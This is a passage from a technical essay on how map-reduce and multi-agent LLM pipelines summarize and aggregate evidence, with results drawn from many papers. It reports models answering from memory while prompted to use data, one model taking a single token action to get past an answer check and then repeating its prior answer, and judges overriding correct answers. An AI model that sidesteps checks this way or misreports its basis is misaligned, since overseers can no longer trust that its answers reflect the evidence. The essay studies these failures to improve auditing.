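Every sentence goes beyond the notes. In the first, "the reports" should be "half the reports", because only three of the six notes record a failure. The second treats two failures on the same date as one incident and adds a cause. The third takes "she" to mean Ortiz, but report 3 makes clear that it was Lind. The last is the hardest to catch. It puts the undated findings in notes 4 and 6 in order, which hides the conflict between them, though the order may be right.

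Real summaries contain similar errors. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) includes several summaries of the novel *Things We Hide from the Light*. One refers to the police chief, Nash, and "his brothers, Knox, Nolan, and Lucian". Only Knox is his brother; other summaries of the book describe Nolan as a US marshal and Lucian as a friend. In another, Nash struggles "throughout the story" with the effects of a car accident, but the expert-written summary places the accident late in the plot. A wrong connecting word can also change the meaning. In an example from *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a character is heartbroken "despite" her love for a man, when she is heartbroken because of it.

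### Copied errors and new ones

To find out which step made an error, one can look for the claim first in the chunk outputs and then in the source.

| In the chunk outputs? | In the source? | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both steps handled the claim correctly |
| Yes | No | A map call made the error and the aggregator copied it |
| No | No | The aggregator made the error |
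| No | Yes | The aggregator guessed or inferred correctly, or used a bypass route |

The claim that one valve made the other fail is in neither the notes nor the reports, so the aggregator introduced it. If note 2 had described an old failure at another plant as a new one and the answer had repeated this, the error would have come from the map call. Both steps contributed to the mistake about Ortiz, because the map call left an ambiguous "she" in a note and the aggregator had to interpret it. If there is a collapse step, the same comparison can be made at each layer, and the error began in the first text that contains it.

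The table omits statements that are accurate for their chunk but wrong for the whole document. One of Ou and Lapata's merged summaries twice describes an investigation and adds that "it was unclear what the outcome would be", then gives the outcome. The outcome was most likely still unclear at the end of the chunk, so checking the chunk output against its own chunk would find no error. The aggregator should have dropped the statement because a later chunk output gave the outcome.

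Claims that combine several notes are also harder to check, because no single passage contains the evidence. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checkers with human judgments on eight datasets. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4o reached 64.1% when it had all the source documents at once, and 63.3% when it compared the summary with one document at a time and kept the best match. The one-document method could also reject a correct claim that needs evidence from two documents. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers, sorts errors in summaries of novels into eight types, including wrong relationships, causes and time order. Finding these errors can require comparing distant chapters.

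A reader who sees only the final summary can miss errors introduced by merging. Chang and colleagues hired four annotators to mark confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. The annotators, who did not have access to the books, marked 353 errors in summaries made by merging and 840 in summaries made by updating a running text. Merging did better on every type of error except inconsistency, with 1.03 per 100 sentences against 0.97 for updating. One inconsistency was a wedding between a mother and her son. A reader can catch that without the book, but not a smooth sentence that joins two unrelated events. The lower error count therefore shows that merged summaries are more coherent, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful to the source.

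### Does merging amplify errors?

A wrong detail in one summary becomes input to the next merge, which may repeat it or build on it. Ou and Lapata start from the view that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations this way. Their experiments use a true map-reduce pipeline with several layers to summarize 151 sets of US federal court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 recent books, averaging about 133,000. Llama 3.1 summarized chunks of 8,000 tokens, then merged neighboring summaries in groups of up to 8,000 tokens until one remained. For comparison, the same model also summarized each document in a single call, with the input cut off at its 128,000-token limit.

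Two of their automatic scores are especially useful here. AlignScore compares a summary with its source. PRISMA splits the summary into single facts and compares them with an expert-written summary, so it penalizes both missing facts and facts that the expert's version doesn't support.

The evidence that merging amplifies errors is mixed. With the 8-billion-parameter model, merging had a lower AlignScore than the single call on legal documents (72.9 against 79.3) and books (55.8 against 60.7). With the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly disappeared. Merging did better on PRISMA in all four comparisons. These scores cover only the final summaries, whereas a direct test would count the errors at each layer to see whether they increase.

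### Bringing source passages into the merge

Ou and Lapata tried three ways of choosing source passages to help the merge call:

- "Extract" uses a small model trained to select important sentences.
- "Retrieve" uses each summary as a search query and takes the passages that match it best.
- "Cite" has the model label each summary sentence with the passage it came from, then keeps the passages with the most citations.

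They used the chosen passages in two ways. "Replace" discards the summaries and merges the passages. "Support" gives the merge call both the summaries and the passages, with an instruction to use the passages "for proofreading only". "Merging with citations" is a separate baseline, in which the model labels its sentences but later merges still receive only summaries. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

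| Method | Legal: AlignScore | Legal: PRISMA | Books: AlignScore | Books: PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 77.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Plain merging | 76.3 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 42.2 |
| Merging with citations | 82.7 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 38.8 |
| Extract-Replace | 79.9 | 42.7 | 59.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieve-Replace | 80.3 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| Cite-Replace | 85.8 | 40.6 | 78.4 | 21.8 |
| Extract-Support | 79.0 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 45.6 |
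| Retrieve-Support | 78.8 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 44.3 |
| Cite-Support | 83.9 | 46.8 | 57.0 | 40.8 |

On books, Cite-Replace has the highest AlignScore but the lowest PRISMA score. Ou and Lapata found that Replace summaries focus on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, so they can match the source closely and still miss the plot. Passages can also mislead when taken out of context. One summary built from extracts includes the warning that Nash "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", which was presumably a joke in the novel. Increasing the merge input from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the smaller model's PRISMA score for Retrieve-Replace on books from 23.3 to 27.9, but Retrieve-Support scored 38.4 with 8,000 tokens.

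Because the scores conflicted, the researchers checked the claims in five summaries of *Things We Hide from the Light* by hand.

| Method | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-Support | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Single call | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Extract-Replace | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

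The hand check agrees with PRISMA about which method is best and which is worst, but it covers only one book. If Extract-Support and plain merging had 22 claims each, which would fit the percentages, the gap between them is three claims. Extract-Support's gains on automatic scores are also modest, and on SummaC, another score that compares summaries with the source, it did slightly worse than plain merging on both datasets. Proofreading against passages probably helps, but not by much. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that assigns one agent to each document, uses the other strategy, replacing intermediate summaries with source text when it merges. That choice looks doubtful given the PRISMA scores and the hand check.

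Replace and Support both give the merge call source text, so the answer may contain a correct claim that appears in none of the chunk outputs. Merging with citations avoids this because the aggregator receives only the chunk outputs. It raised AlignScore on legal documents by 6.4 points with the larger model and 9.1 with the smaller one, while PRISMA fell slightly. The model wrote citations at every step, so they could have helped the map calls, the merges or both.

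### One merge or many

Each merge rewrites its input and may distort a fact. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) therefore recommends merging many pairs at once in layers, instead of adding one text at a time to a growing result. With 64 notes, adding them one by one rewrites the earliest 63 times, while merging in pairs rewrites each note only six times. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of corrupting a given fact, the fact would survive 63 rewrites about 28% of the time and six rewrites about 89% of the time, although real error rates surely vary from one merge to the next.

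A single merge of all 64 notes rewrites each note only once, but it gives the model much more to handle in one call. *IOAgent* (2026), which diagnoses slow data access on supercomputers, compared a single merge with merging in pairs on four summaries using Llama 3 70B. The single merge lost a finding about non-sequential access, a recommendation to use a particular software library, and the references for both, while merging in pairs kept them. This is one example with an older model, so the best group size for a given pipeline still needs measuring.

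### Where in a long summary errors appear

Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the document that best supported it, then compared the sentences' accuracy by that document's position in the long input. On four of their six datasets, most models were less accurate about documents in the middle than about the first or last. Each summary came from a single call on ordinary documents.

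GPT-4o also summarized the same documents with the most important ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The order clearly matters, but the middle isn't always the worst place. It gave the lowest score on two datasets and the highest on two others. On a set of scientific abstracts, the middle scored 62.1%, against 67.6% and 68.2% for the other two positions. On a much longer input of about 88,000 words, the end was best by far, at 84.6% against 62.7% for the beginning.

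Errors also depend on position in the output. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts. With Llama 3.1 8B and an 8,000-token input, source accuracy fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Human-written summaries didn't show this decline at the end, so it isn't just a result of how people arrange summaries. It may be because the model relies more on its own earlier sentences as the text grows. Llama's attention to text it had already written was nearly four times as high when it wrote the last sentence as when it wrote earlier ones. Mistral 7B showed neither that shift nor a consistent decline in accuracy, which fits this explanation, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

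These results also come from single calls, but an aggregator is a single call too, and its input can be very long (about half a million tokens in the transcript pipeline described earlier). Notes in the middle of such an input are probably no safer than documents in the middle of an ordinary prompt. A developer can test whether position affects the output by shuffling the notes and rerunning the aggregator.

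The two studies also tried chunk-and-merge pipelines, with opposite results. In Yang and colleagues' test on 7,000-token inputs, merging reduced the drop in the last part from 10.3 points to 2.0 and raised average accuracy from about 0.72 to 0.77. Wan and colleagues found that merging made GPT-4o's summaries less accurate than a single call on all five datasets, whether the pipeline merged summaries two at a time or all at once. The smaller Llama model may have had more to gain from short inputs, but this is only a guess because the studies also used different texts and scoring methods.

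### Claims that only some notes support

When models summarize several texts, they often present a finding from one text as a general one. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models to report only points that appeared in more than one document. The researchers checked the errors by hand and found that more than 70% of each model's errors broke the instructions. At least 80% of those were points that the documents did not share. An engineer who asks which faults recur across the reports could get a fault that only one report mentions.

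The paper's headline figure of up to 75% hallucinated content counts every point in a summary that doesn't match a reference list, including correct points that are vague or off-topic. Outright fabrications made up less than 9% of the errors in the hand check. When the documents contained nothing on the requested topic, GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases, despite instructions to reply that it had found no insights. The models tested generally became more likely to do this as the number of documents grew. For map-reduce, this is more worrying than the 75% figure, because an aggregator is in a similar position when none of its notes address the question. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably.

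### When the evidence changes

A good aggregator should also change its conclusion when the balance of the notes changes. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez et al., 2023) tested this with film reviews. Each input was a list of about 27 reviews averaging 31 tokens each, very similar to an aggregator's input except that people wrote the reviews. The researchers removed between 10% and 100% of the positive reviews from mixed sets, then did the same with the negative ones, and used a separate model to measure the sentiment of each new summary.

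The summaries changed less than they should have. Their sentiment tended to jump between positive and negative instead of shifting gradually with the mix. GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the films' actual ratings on the full sets, but at only 0.68 with the sentiment of the altered sets. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized the original summaries. GPT-4's prompt also included the film's title, so training data about the film's reputation could have influenced its summaries.

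Changing the order of the film reviews also affected the sentiment of the summaries, though less for GPT-4 than for most other models. In a second test, on medical reviews, the researchers removed trials so that the overall finding should flip between a significant effect and none. GPT-4's summaries matched the new finding only 53% of the time, compared with 64% for the original sets. The tool used to identify the summaries' findings was only 68.6% accurate on human-written summaries, so the medical result is weaker evidence than the film one.

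One remedy was to generate several different summaries and keep the one whose sentiment best matched the average of the inputs. This raised the correlation for PRIMERA, a model built for summarizing several documents, from 0.78 to 0.88. The method works only if a program can compute the right balance independently, and that program could then report the balance directly.

Changing all the evidence at once has a much stronger effect. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave models the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and asked for the overall conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 out of 5 for agreement with the published conclusion when the abstracts were accurate, 2.10 when it had only the title, and 1.01 when every factual claim in the abstracts was reversed. The other models also followed the false evidence.

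Ha and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since the models failed to reject false evidence. For someone auditing a pipeline, it is partly good news because it suggests that the conclusion depended on the inputs and not just on memory. But it also means that an aggregator may faithfully pass on mistakes from its map calls. The reversed abstracts all pointed the same way, so the models had no conflicting evidence to notice. DeYoung and colleagues' partial changes were a harder test of whether a model weighs its evidence.

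Weighing evidence also requires knowing which notes are independent. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a medical claim, a report of a trial that supported it, and a second report that came from either a new trial or a later analysis of the first. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the new trial in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. But when it had to combine the evidence in a separate call, it counted the later analysis as independent support in all five attempts on each topic. The repeated attempts used the same inputs, so they show consistent behavior on only three cases.

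A map-reduce pipeline could make the same mistake if two inspection reports described one valve failure and the aggregator counted two. On each of two further topics, telling GPT-5.5 to group reports by trial cut its error rate from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave weight to new trials. Results for other models were mixed. The reports in that test included trial identifiers, so for a similar instruction to work on inspection reports, the map calls would need to record which valve each finding concerns.

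## When the aggregator overrides the intermediate outputs

An aggregator can have accurate, complete chunk outputs and still return an answer that contradicts or disregards them. Such an override can happen in at least three ways, which the six inspection reports can illustrate:

- The aggregator answers from memory. Suppose the plant is well known and a news story in the model's training data mentioned five valve failures. The notes record three, but the aggregator outputs 5.
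- It solves the problem again. A re-grounded aggregator skims the six reports itself, misses the seized valve in report 3, and outputs 2.
- It sides with a majority against a correct minority. The engineer asks whether the plant uses any recalled valves. One note records a recalled valve, the other five don't mention recalls, and the aggregator answers no.

An aggregator usually needs the source to solve the problem again. In a strict pipeline it doesn't see the source, so the main risks are that it relies on memory or follows a false majority. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of system, especially groups of agents that all work on the same question, and their override rates don't transfer directly to map-reduce.

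### Recursive language models

One of the clearest published overrides happened in a recursive language model, a design from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). Software stores the long input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in a model's context window. A "root" model receives only a few facts about the input, such as its length and opening characters, and writes code that can search the text, split it, and call a model on any piece. These sub-calls work much like map calls, and the code stores their results in more variables. After each round, the root receives only a short extract of what the code printed.

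The root can finish by naming a variable, whose contents the software then returns, or by writing out an answer itself. If the code filled that variable from the sub-calls' results, the returned answer depends on those results, but an answer the root writes itself might not. The root acts as the aggregator, but the pipeline isn't strict because the root can open the source at any time.

The design often works well. OOLONG-Pairs tasks require finding every pair of entries that meets some condition. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on them in a single call and 58.0 as the root of a recursive system. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 0.1 and 23.1 in the same two setups.

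In one successful run, the root model, GPT-5, had to search 1,000 documents (8.3 million tokens) for the winner of a beauty contest at a festival named after a vegetable stew. Its first keyword search included "dinengdeng" and "La Union", which the question doesn't mention, so the model's memory evidently guided the search. But the winner's name came from a sub-call that read one of the articles, and the root returned that name after two more sub-calls. Memory did no harm here because it only affected where the root looked.

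### A finished answer that the root never returned

Qwen3-Coder's run on one OOLONG-Pairs task went differently. The input was a list of 787 trivia questions, each with a date and a user ID. The task was to list every pair of users who had both asked at least one question whose answer was an abbreviation, or a description or abstract concept. The list had no category labels, so a model had to classify the questions first. Zhang and colleagues describe the run step by step:

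1. The root printed the start of the input and split the text into lines.
2. It sent the lines to sub-calls in batches of 100, and the sub-calls returned a category for each question.
3. Ordinary code grouped the categories by user, found 131 users who qualified, and generated every pair of them, which makes about 8,500 pairs.
4. The code saved the formatted list in a variable. Unless the sub-calls had misclassified something, the task was finished.
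5. The root tried to return the variable, but the software did not accept the attempt.
6. The root checked the pairs, printed the first and last of them, and printed some statistics.
7. It classified the questions again with new sub-calls, then repeated the whole process several more times.
8. When the software prompted it for a final answer, the root wrote one itself. That answer was wrong, and the root never returned the list it had built.

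The sub-calls' outputs did not determine the final answer, even though the root had spent most of the run producing them. An auditor of those outputs would have found a complete list of pairs but could not have predicted the system's answer. The root had received only short extracts of its printouts, so its context probably contained no full list to copy into the answer.

This is a single run, and misused output commands may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt didn't suit Qwen3-Coder and that nobody had trained the model for this role. In other runs by the same model, which they collected as training data, 16% of turns misused the command for a written answer and 13% misused the command for returning a variable. An override can therefore begin as a formatting mistake rather than a disagreement between the root and its sub-calls about the answer.

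### The wrong magic numbers

Wang (2026) reproduced the design with two other models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. One test hides a number in a long, unrelated text, and the model has to report the "special magic numbers" that the text mentions. In one run, DeepSeek v3.2 answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable. The model wrote that the text mentioned them, but they came from its training.

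Each condition had only 20 items and a single run. DeepSeek found the number in all 20 when it read the text directly, in 17 as the root of a recursive system, and in 14 when the sub-calls could make their own sub-calls. The physics answer came from that third condition. Wang describes such answers as occasional and doesn't count how many of the six misses were of this kind.

Wang blames the recursive sub-calls for the error, but the final output doesn't show which call wrote the numbers. If the root wrote them after a sub-call had found the right number, the root overrode its intermediate output. If a sub-call wrote them and the root passed them on, the root used its intermediate output correctly, and the error was in source accuracy. Distinguishing these cases requires a log of every sub-call.

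### Memory against context

Current models can also answer from memory without any recursion. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. They prompted each model to compute its values from the data, but GPT-5.5 answered without using any tool on 54% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 24%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra used a tool in almost every run.

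Overall, the models were right in 7% of the runs where they answered without a tool and 44% of the runs where they looked at the data first. The two groups of runs had different mixes of models and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of looking at the data. But GPT-5.5's own accuracy more than doubled when it used tools.

The researchers then tried to force GPT-5.5 to look. In one version, software rejected every answer until the model had taken at least one action. In another, it rejected answers until the model had made as many calls as a multi-agent system had made on the same task. GPT-5.5 typically took one action and then repeated an answer until the software accepted it. In 50% to 86% of runs, this was the same answer it had given before looking. On KramaBench, a set of questions about large collections of files, accuracy rose from 22% to about 40% in both versions. The multi-agent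 system, in which a planner asked specialist agents for particular evidence, reached 73%.

An aggregator has the chunk outputs in its prompt, unlike an agent that hasn't opened a file. The forced runs are closer to the aggregator's situation because the model already had some data in its context, although a single quick action may not have returned anything useful. Ha and colleagues' medical experiment, in which models followed abstracts with reversed claims, is closer still. It suggests that models more readily use evidence already in the prompt than evidence they must fetch, which would favor map-reduce. A direct test would give an aggregator accurate chunk outputs that contradict its memory, and none of these experiments did that.

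When a model is given a description of the evidence, it can also answer without reading the evidence itself. On one of Sourati and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.4 opened the right file and correctly answered "São Paulo". When its prompt also included a description of the data that named this file but didn't give the answer, it repeatedly answered "Lima" without opening any files. A chunk output such as "Report 3 lists the valve test results" could have a similar effect, since it makes the aggregator's input look complete while leaving out the results.

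The supplied text shouldn't always take priority over the model's memory. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that giving tools to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its score by 10.4 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, but lowered it by 5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes the loss to retrieved text that displaced correct knowledge. The model's memory can be the better source for general science, but when the source is a plant's private inspection reports, the notes should nearly always take priority.

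### Correct answers that lose the vote

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the same questions as a group. Each model could propose an answer or vote for an existing one. After the vote, the winning model read all the answers and wrote the final response. On the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, at least one model was right in 95.5% of cases, but the system scored 87.4%, which means 25 final answers were wrong. In 16 of these, at least one model had the right answer, and in five of the 16, two or more did.

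*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu et al., 2026) cites these figures and describes the gap as correct answers that the system discarded. The system did discard a correct answer in each of the 16 cases, but reaching 95.5% would require a way to tell which model to believe on every question. If four models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but nobody could score 68% by choosing among their guesses. The group also slightly outscored its best member, which got 85.9%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

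One of the lost answers was to a question about how many of six stars a particular telescope instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered two, having worked out that the star Canopus was bright enough to overload the detector. The other three models answered three. The system chose Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer on the stated grounds that Gemini had recognized that Canopus would overload the detector, although according to Tian and colleagues, only Claude had taken this into account.

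Models sometimes vote for an answer because it already has votes. When they could see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1% when they couldn't. In the logs, models cited an answer's majority as a reason to vote for it.

When several voters each attempt the whole question, agreement among them is evidence. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 78% of the time. In a map-reduce pipeline, each map call sees a different part of the source, and a single chunk may contain the only relevant fact. If one note records a recalled valve, the five notes that don't mention recalls don't count as votes against it. An aggregator that follows the most common chunk answer can therefore override the only note with the relevant fact. Counting votes makes sense when several chunks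 cover the same fact, such as two reports on the same valve.

### How often a judge's overrides are right

Many systems use a language model as a judge instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how such a judge behaves. Three agents answered each question, and the judge read their reasoning and picked one of their answers. The researchers counted an override whenever the judge's choice differed from the most common answer.

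They compared this judge with their own system, AgentAuditor, which arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree. The steps the agents share form the trunk, and a new branch starts wherever their reasoning diverges. A model called the auditor compares the few steps after each split instead of reading every argument in full. The researchers trained one version of the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to a right answer and the other to a wrong one.

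The first two columns of figures below cover contested questions, where the agents disagreed. The last two are estimates calculated from the paper's accuracy and recovery percentages, on about 2,400 questions from MuSiQue and 3,000 from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset.

| Method and dataset | Contested questions overridden | Overrides that were right | Wrong majority answers corrected | Right majority answers lost |
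|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, MuSiQue | 49.2% | 21.9% | about 150 | about 130 |
| Judge, TriviaQA | 45.7% | 29.8% | about 150 | about 190 |
| Trained auditor, MuSiQue | 50.3% | 25.8% | about 190 | about 80 |
| Trained auditor, TriviaQA | 25.6% | 38.8% | about 140 | about 30 |

The low share of correct overrides makes the judge look worse than it was, because most of its failed overrides replaced one wrong answer with another and didn't change the score. On MuSiQue, its gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and its accuracy was 30.5%, compared with 29.8% for a majority vote. On TriviaQA, it lost more correct answers than it gained, and its accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 59.9% for a majority vote.

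The trained auditor did better than the judge mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it corrected slightly fewer mistakes than the judge but made only about a sixth as many right answers wrong. It had the advantage of training on examples from the same datasets it was tested on, and a developer working with private documents may not have such examples.

Choosing better among the agents' answers can fix only some errors, because none of the three agents had the right answer in 83.1% of the majority vote's mistakes on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA. The equivalent in a strict map-reduce pipeline is a fact that every chunk output omits.

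### Solving the problem again

Yang and colleagues also tested a model that solved each problem afresh instead of choosing between the agents' arguments. They reported results separately for problems where the majority was right and for those where only a minority was. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Method | Accuracy when the majority was right | Accuracy when only a minority was right |
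|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge | 90% | 7% |
| Solving again | 77% | 35% |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% |

Solving again rescued about a third of the correct minority answers but spoiled nearly a quarter of the correct majority ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the majority is wrong. Let *e* be the share of problems on which it is wrong, *a* the chance that the new method corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. Overriding raises accuracy only if

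*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*, or equivalently *e* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The GSM8K figures imply that, on problems at least one agent got right, solving again raises accuracy when the majority is wrong more than about 40% of the time. The threshold is about 60% for the judge and about 4% for AgentAuditor. The agents in these tests were small models, so the thresholds will differ for current ones. The formula also applies to map-reduce if *e* is the share of questions on which the chunk outputs point to a wrong answer. An aggregator that often overrides good notes can lower accuracy even if it also corrects some bad ones.

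Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt for recursive language models working on long problems made up of linked subproblems. The prompt forbids the root from solving anything itself and tells it to build the final answer only by looking up stored results. With GPT-5.2, this prompt raised the share of problems solved from 50.6% to 65.6% overall, and from 5.6% to 32.0% on the mathematics problems. The prompt also gave detailed advice on splitting problems and checking each result, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to the ban on solving.

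### The case for overrides

The best argument for allowing overrides is that chunk outputs are sometimes wrong. When note 2 wrongly records a new failure, an aggregator that counts from the notes outputs 4, but one that rereads report 2 can output the correct answer, 3. A reader who only wants the right answer would prefer the one that rereads the report.

The aggregator can correct a note only if it has some sign that the note is wrong and another way to get the fact. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting faults into a chain of arithmetic steps run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a calculation tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and reached the right final answer in all 30 attempts. It never recovered from corrupted information in the context or from conflicting results from other agents, in 30 attempts at each. Retrying didn't help because the fault was still there.

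A corrupted value looks like any other number, unlike a failed tool, which gives an obvious error. Wrong chunk outputs are usually hard to spot in the same way, since a false note about a valve reads much like a true one. The results suggest that aggregators will be best at correcting the most obvious errors. The complete failures may overstate the problem, though, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the chain's design makes some of them inevitable.

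A separate checking stage can accept wrong answers and reject good evidence. In the multi-agent system that Sourati and colleagues tested, a verifier model accepted each result or sent it back. With the strongest models, it approved 87% of the wrong answers. With GPT-6 Astra, it also rejected usable evidence. One question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra answered correctly in four calls when it worked alone. In the multi-agent system, the verifier did not accept a table labeled "Fraud and Other" as data on fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that it could not determine the answer.

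A model that is good at catching other agents' errors may still use their good outputs inaccurately. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models as coordinators of seven other agents and scored them on both skills. Scores for detecting and recovering from errors ranged from 25 to 97, while scores for using the agents' outputs without inventing anything ranged only from 58 to 70. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score for handling errors but only 66 for using outputs accurately.

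The main objection to overrides is that the chunk outputs no longer explain the answer, even when the override is right. An engineer who counts four failures in the notes and sees the answer 3 can't tell whether the aggregator fixed a bad note or dropped a good one. Finding out means rereading the reports, which is the work the pipeline was supposed to save. In the TriviaQA test, trusting every override would have been less accurate than ignoring them all, because the judge's overrides lost more right answers than they gained.

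How much an override matters depends on why someone keeps the chunk outputs. Corrections that improve accuracy on average are worth having in a rough summary that nobody will check. But when an engineer must defend a count of safety failures, a silent correction is a defect even if the count is right, because the notes support a different number. The aggregator could instead identify the note it rejected and the evidence it used, so the engineer would need to reread only one report. The evidence matters more than the aggregator's stated reason, which can be wrong, as it was for the vote on the telescope question.

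## Testing dependence by editing the intermediate outputs

Reading the notes reveals an override, but it can't expose an aggregator that always outputs 3 and happens to be right. To catch that one, an engineer can change a note and see whether the answer changes with it:

1. Save the question, the chunk outputs, and the aggregator's prompt and settings.
2. Edit one chunk output so that a different answer follows from the whole set, and write that answer down.
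3. Rerun only the aggregator. Rerunning the map calls would overwrite the edited note.
4. Compare the new answer with the one written down.

In the earlier notation, where Y is the original answer, the answer after an edit to note i is

Yᵢ\* = R(q, M₁, …, Mᵢ\*, …, Mₙ).

The question, the aggregator and the other notes stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the edit. The aggregator passes if Yᵢ\* equals T, the answer written down in step 2. If the pipeline has a collapse step, the engineer has to rerun that too.

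### Edits to the six reports

The six original notes record three valve failures, in reports 1, 3 and 6. These changes test different things:

| Change to the notes | Answer that should follow |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Note 6 becomes "No defects found" | 2 |
| Note 4 becomes "Drain valve cracked; replaced" | 4 |
| Note 1 becomes "Replaced relief valve, which would not reseat" | 3 |
| Delete note 4 | 3 |
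| Swap all six notes for those of a plant with five failures | 5 |

The always-3 aggregator passes half of these tests, so a test set needs enough edits that should change the answer. The reworded note 1 and the deletion of note 4 are still useful, because an aggregator that reacts to any change would fail those tests.

The aggregator that drops note 3 misses the target after the edit to note 6, but its answer moves by the right amount, so it is worth recording both whether the answer matches the target and how far it moves.

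An edit also has to leave a clear right answer. If reports 4 and 6 describe the same valve and the engineer edits the note for only one of them, the two notes may conflict, and it could be reasonable for the aggregator to discount the edited one.

### Measuring sampling noise

An aggregator can give different answers to identical notes. Suppose it runs 20 times on the original notes and outputs 3 in 17 runs and 2 in the other three. After the edit to note 6, it outputs 2 in 16 of 20 runs. The edit has raised the share of runs that give the target answer from 15% to 80%, an effect of 65 percentage points. In general, the effect is

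Pr(Yᵢ\* = T) − Pr(Y = T).

A single rerun of this aggregator would have about a 15% chance of outputting 2 even if the edit had no effect. Twenty runs still give a rough measure, because the standard error on a share of 80% is about 9 percentage points.

Somov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by turning random sampling off, but some models don't allow that. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol without control over its sampling. On 3% of their control questions, the model switched between a right and a wrong answer when given the same input.

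### Deletion, edits and swaps

Deleting a note is the easiest change to make, but the aggregator then has five notes for six reports and may respond to the gap as well as to the lost content. Editing a note keeps the format and lets the tester predict a specific change in the final output, though someone has to write the edit and check its implications. Swapping in a real output from another document set keeps the text looking normal, but that output was written for a different question.

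Some tests measure only whether the output changes. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranked the agents in 30 workflows by influence. For each agent, a language model wrote a replacement output that differed as much as possible from the original but was still a valid response to the agent's input. *CAIR* then measured the distance between vectors of the old and new final outputs. This works for finding influential agents, but it doesn't compare the new final output with an expected answer. "The plant had three valve failures" and "the plant had two valve failures" probably have very similar vectors, while a wrong answer in new wording could score as a large change.

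A swap can also separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied pairs of models that pass internal numerical states to each other instead of text. The receiving model got either no message, the right message, a message about another problem, or a message it had generated itself. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the right message lowered accuracy by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. This small total concealed two larger effects:

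−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

A message about another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. These figures come from 100 problems with three runs each, averaged over four different swapped messages per problem. With Qwen3-8B and 60 problems, both estimates changed sign, so the pattern isn't general. On Qwen3-4B, the self-generated message did about as well as the sender's, which suggests that the useful content didn't have to come from another model.

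The same comparisons work for an aggregator. An engineer can run it with no notes, another plant's notes, and the real notes. To measure how well a model can answer from general knowledge, a useful fourth condition is notes that a model writes from the question alone.

### Facts that appear in several notes

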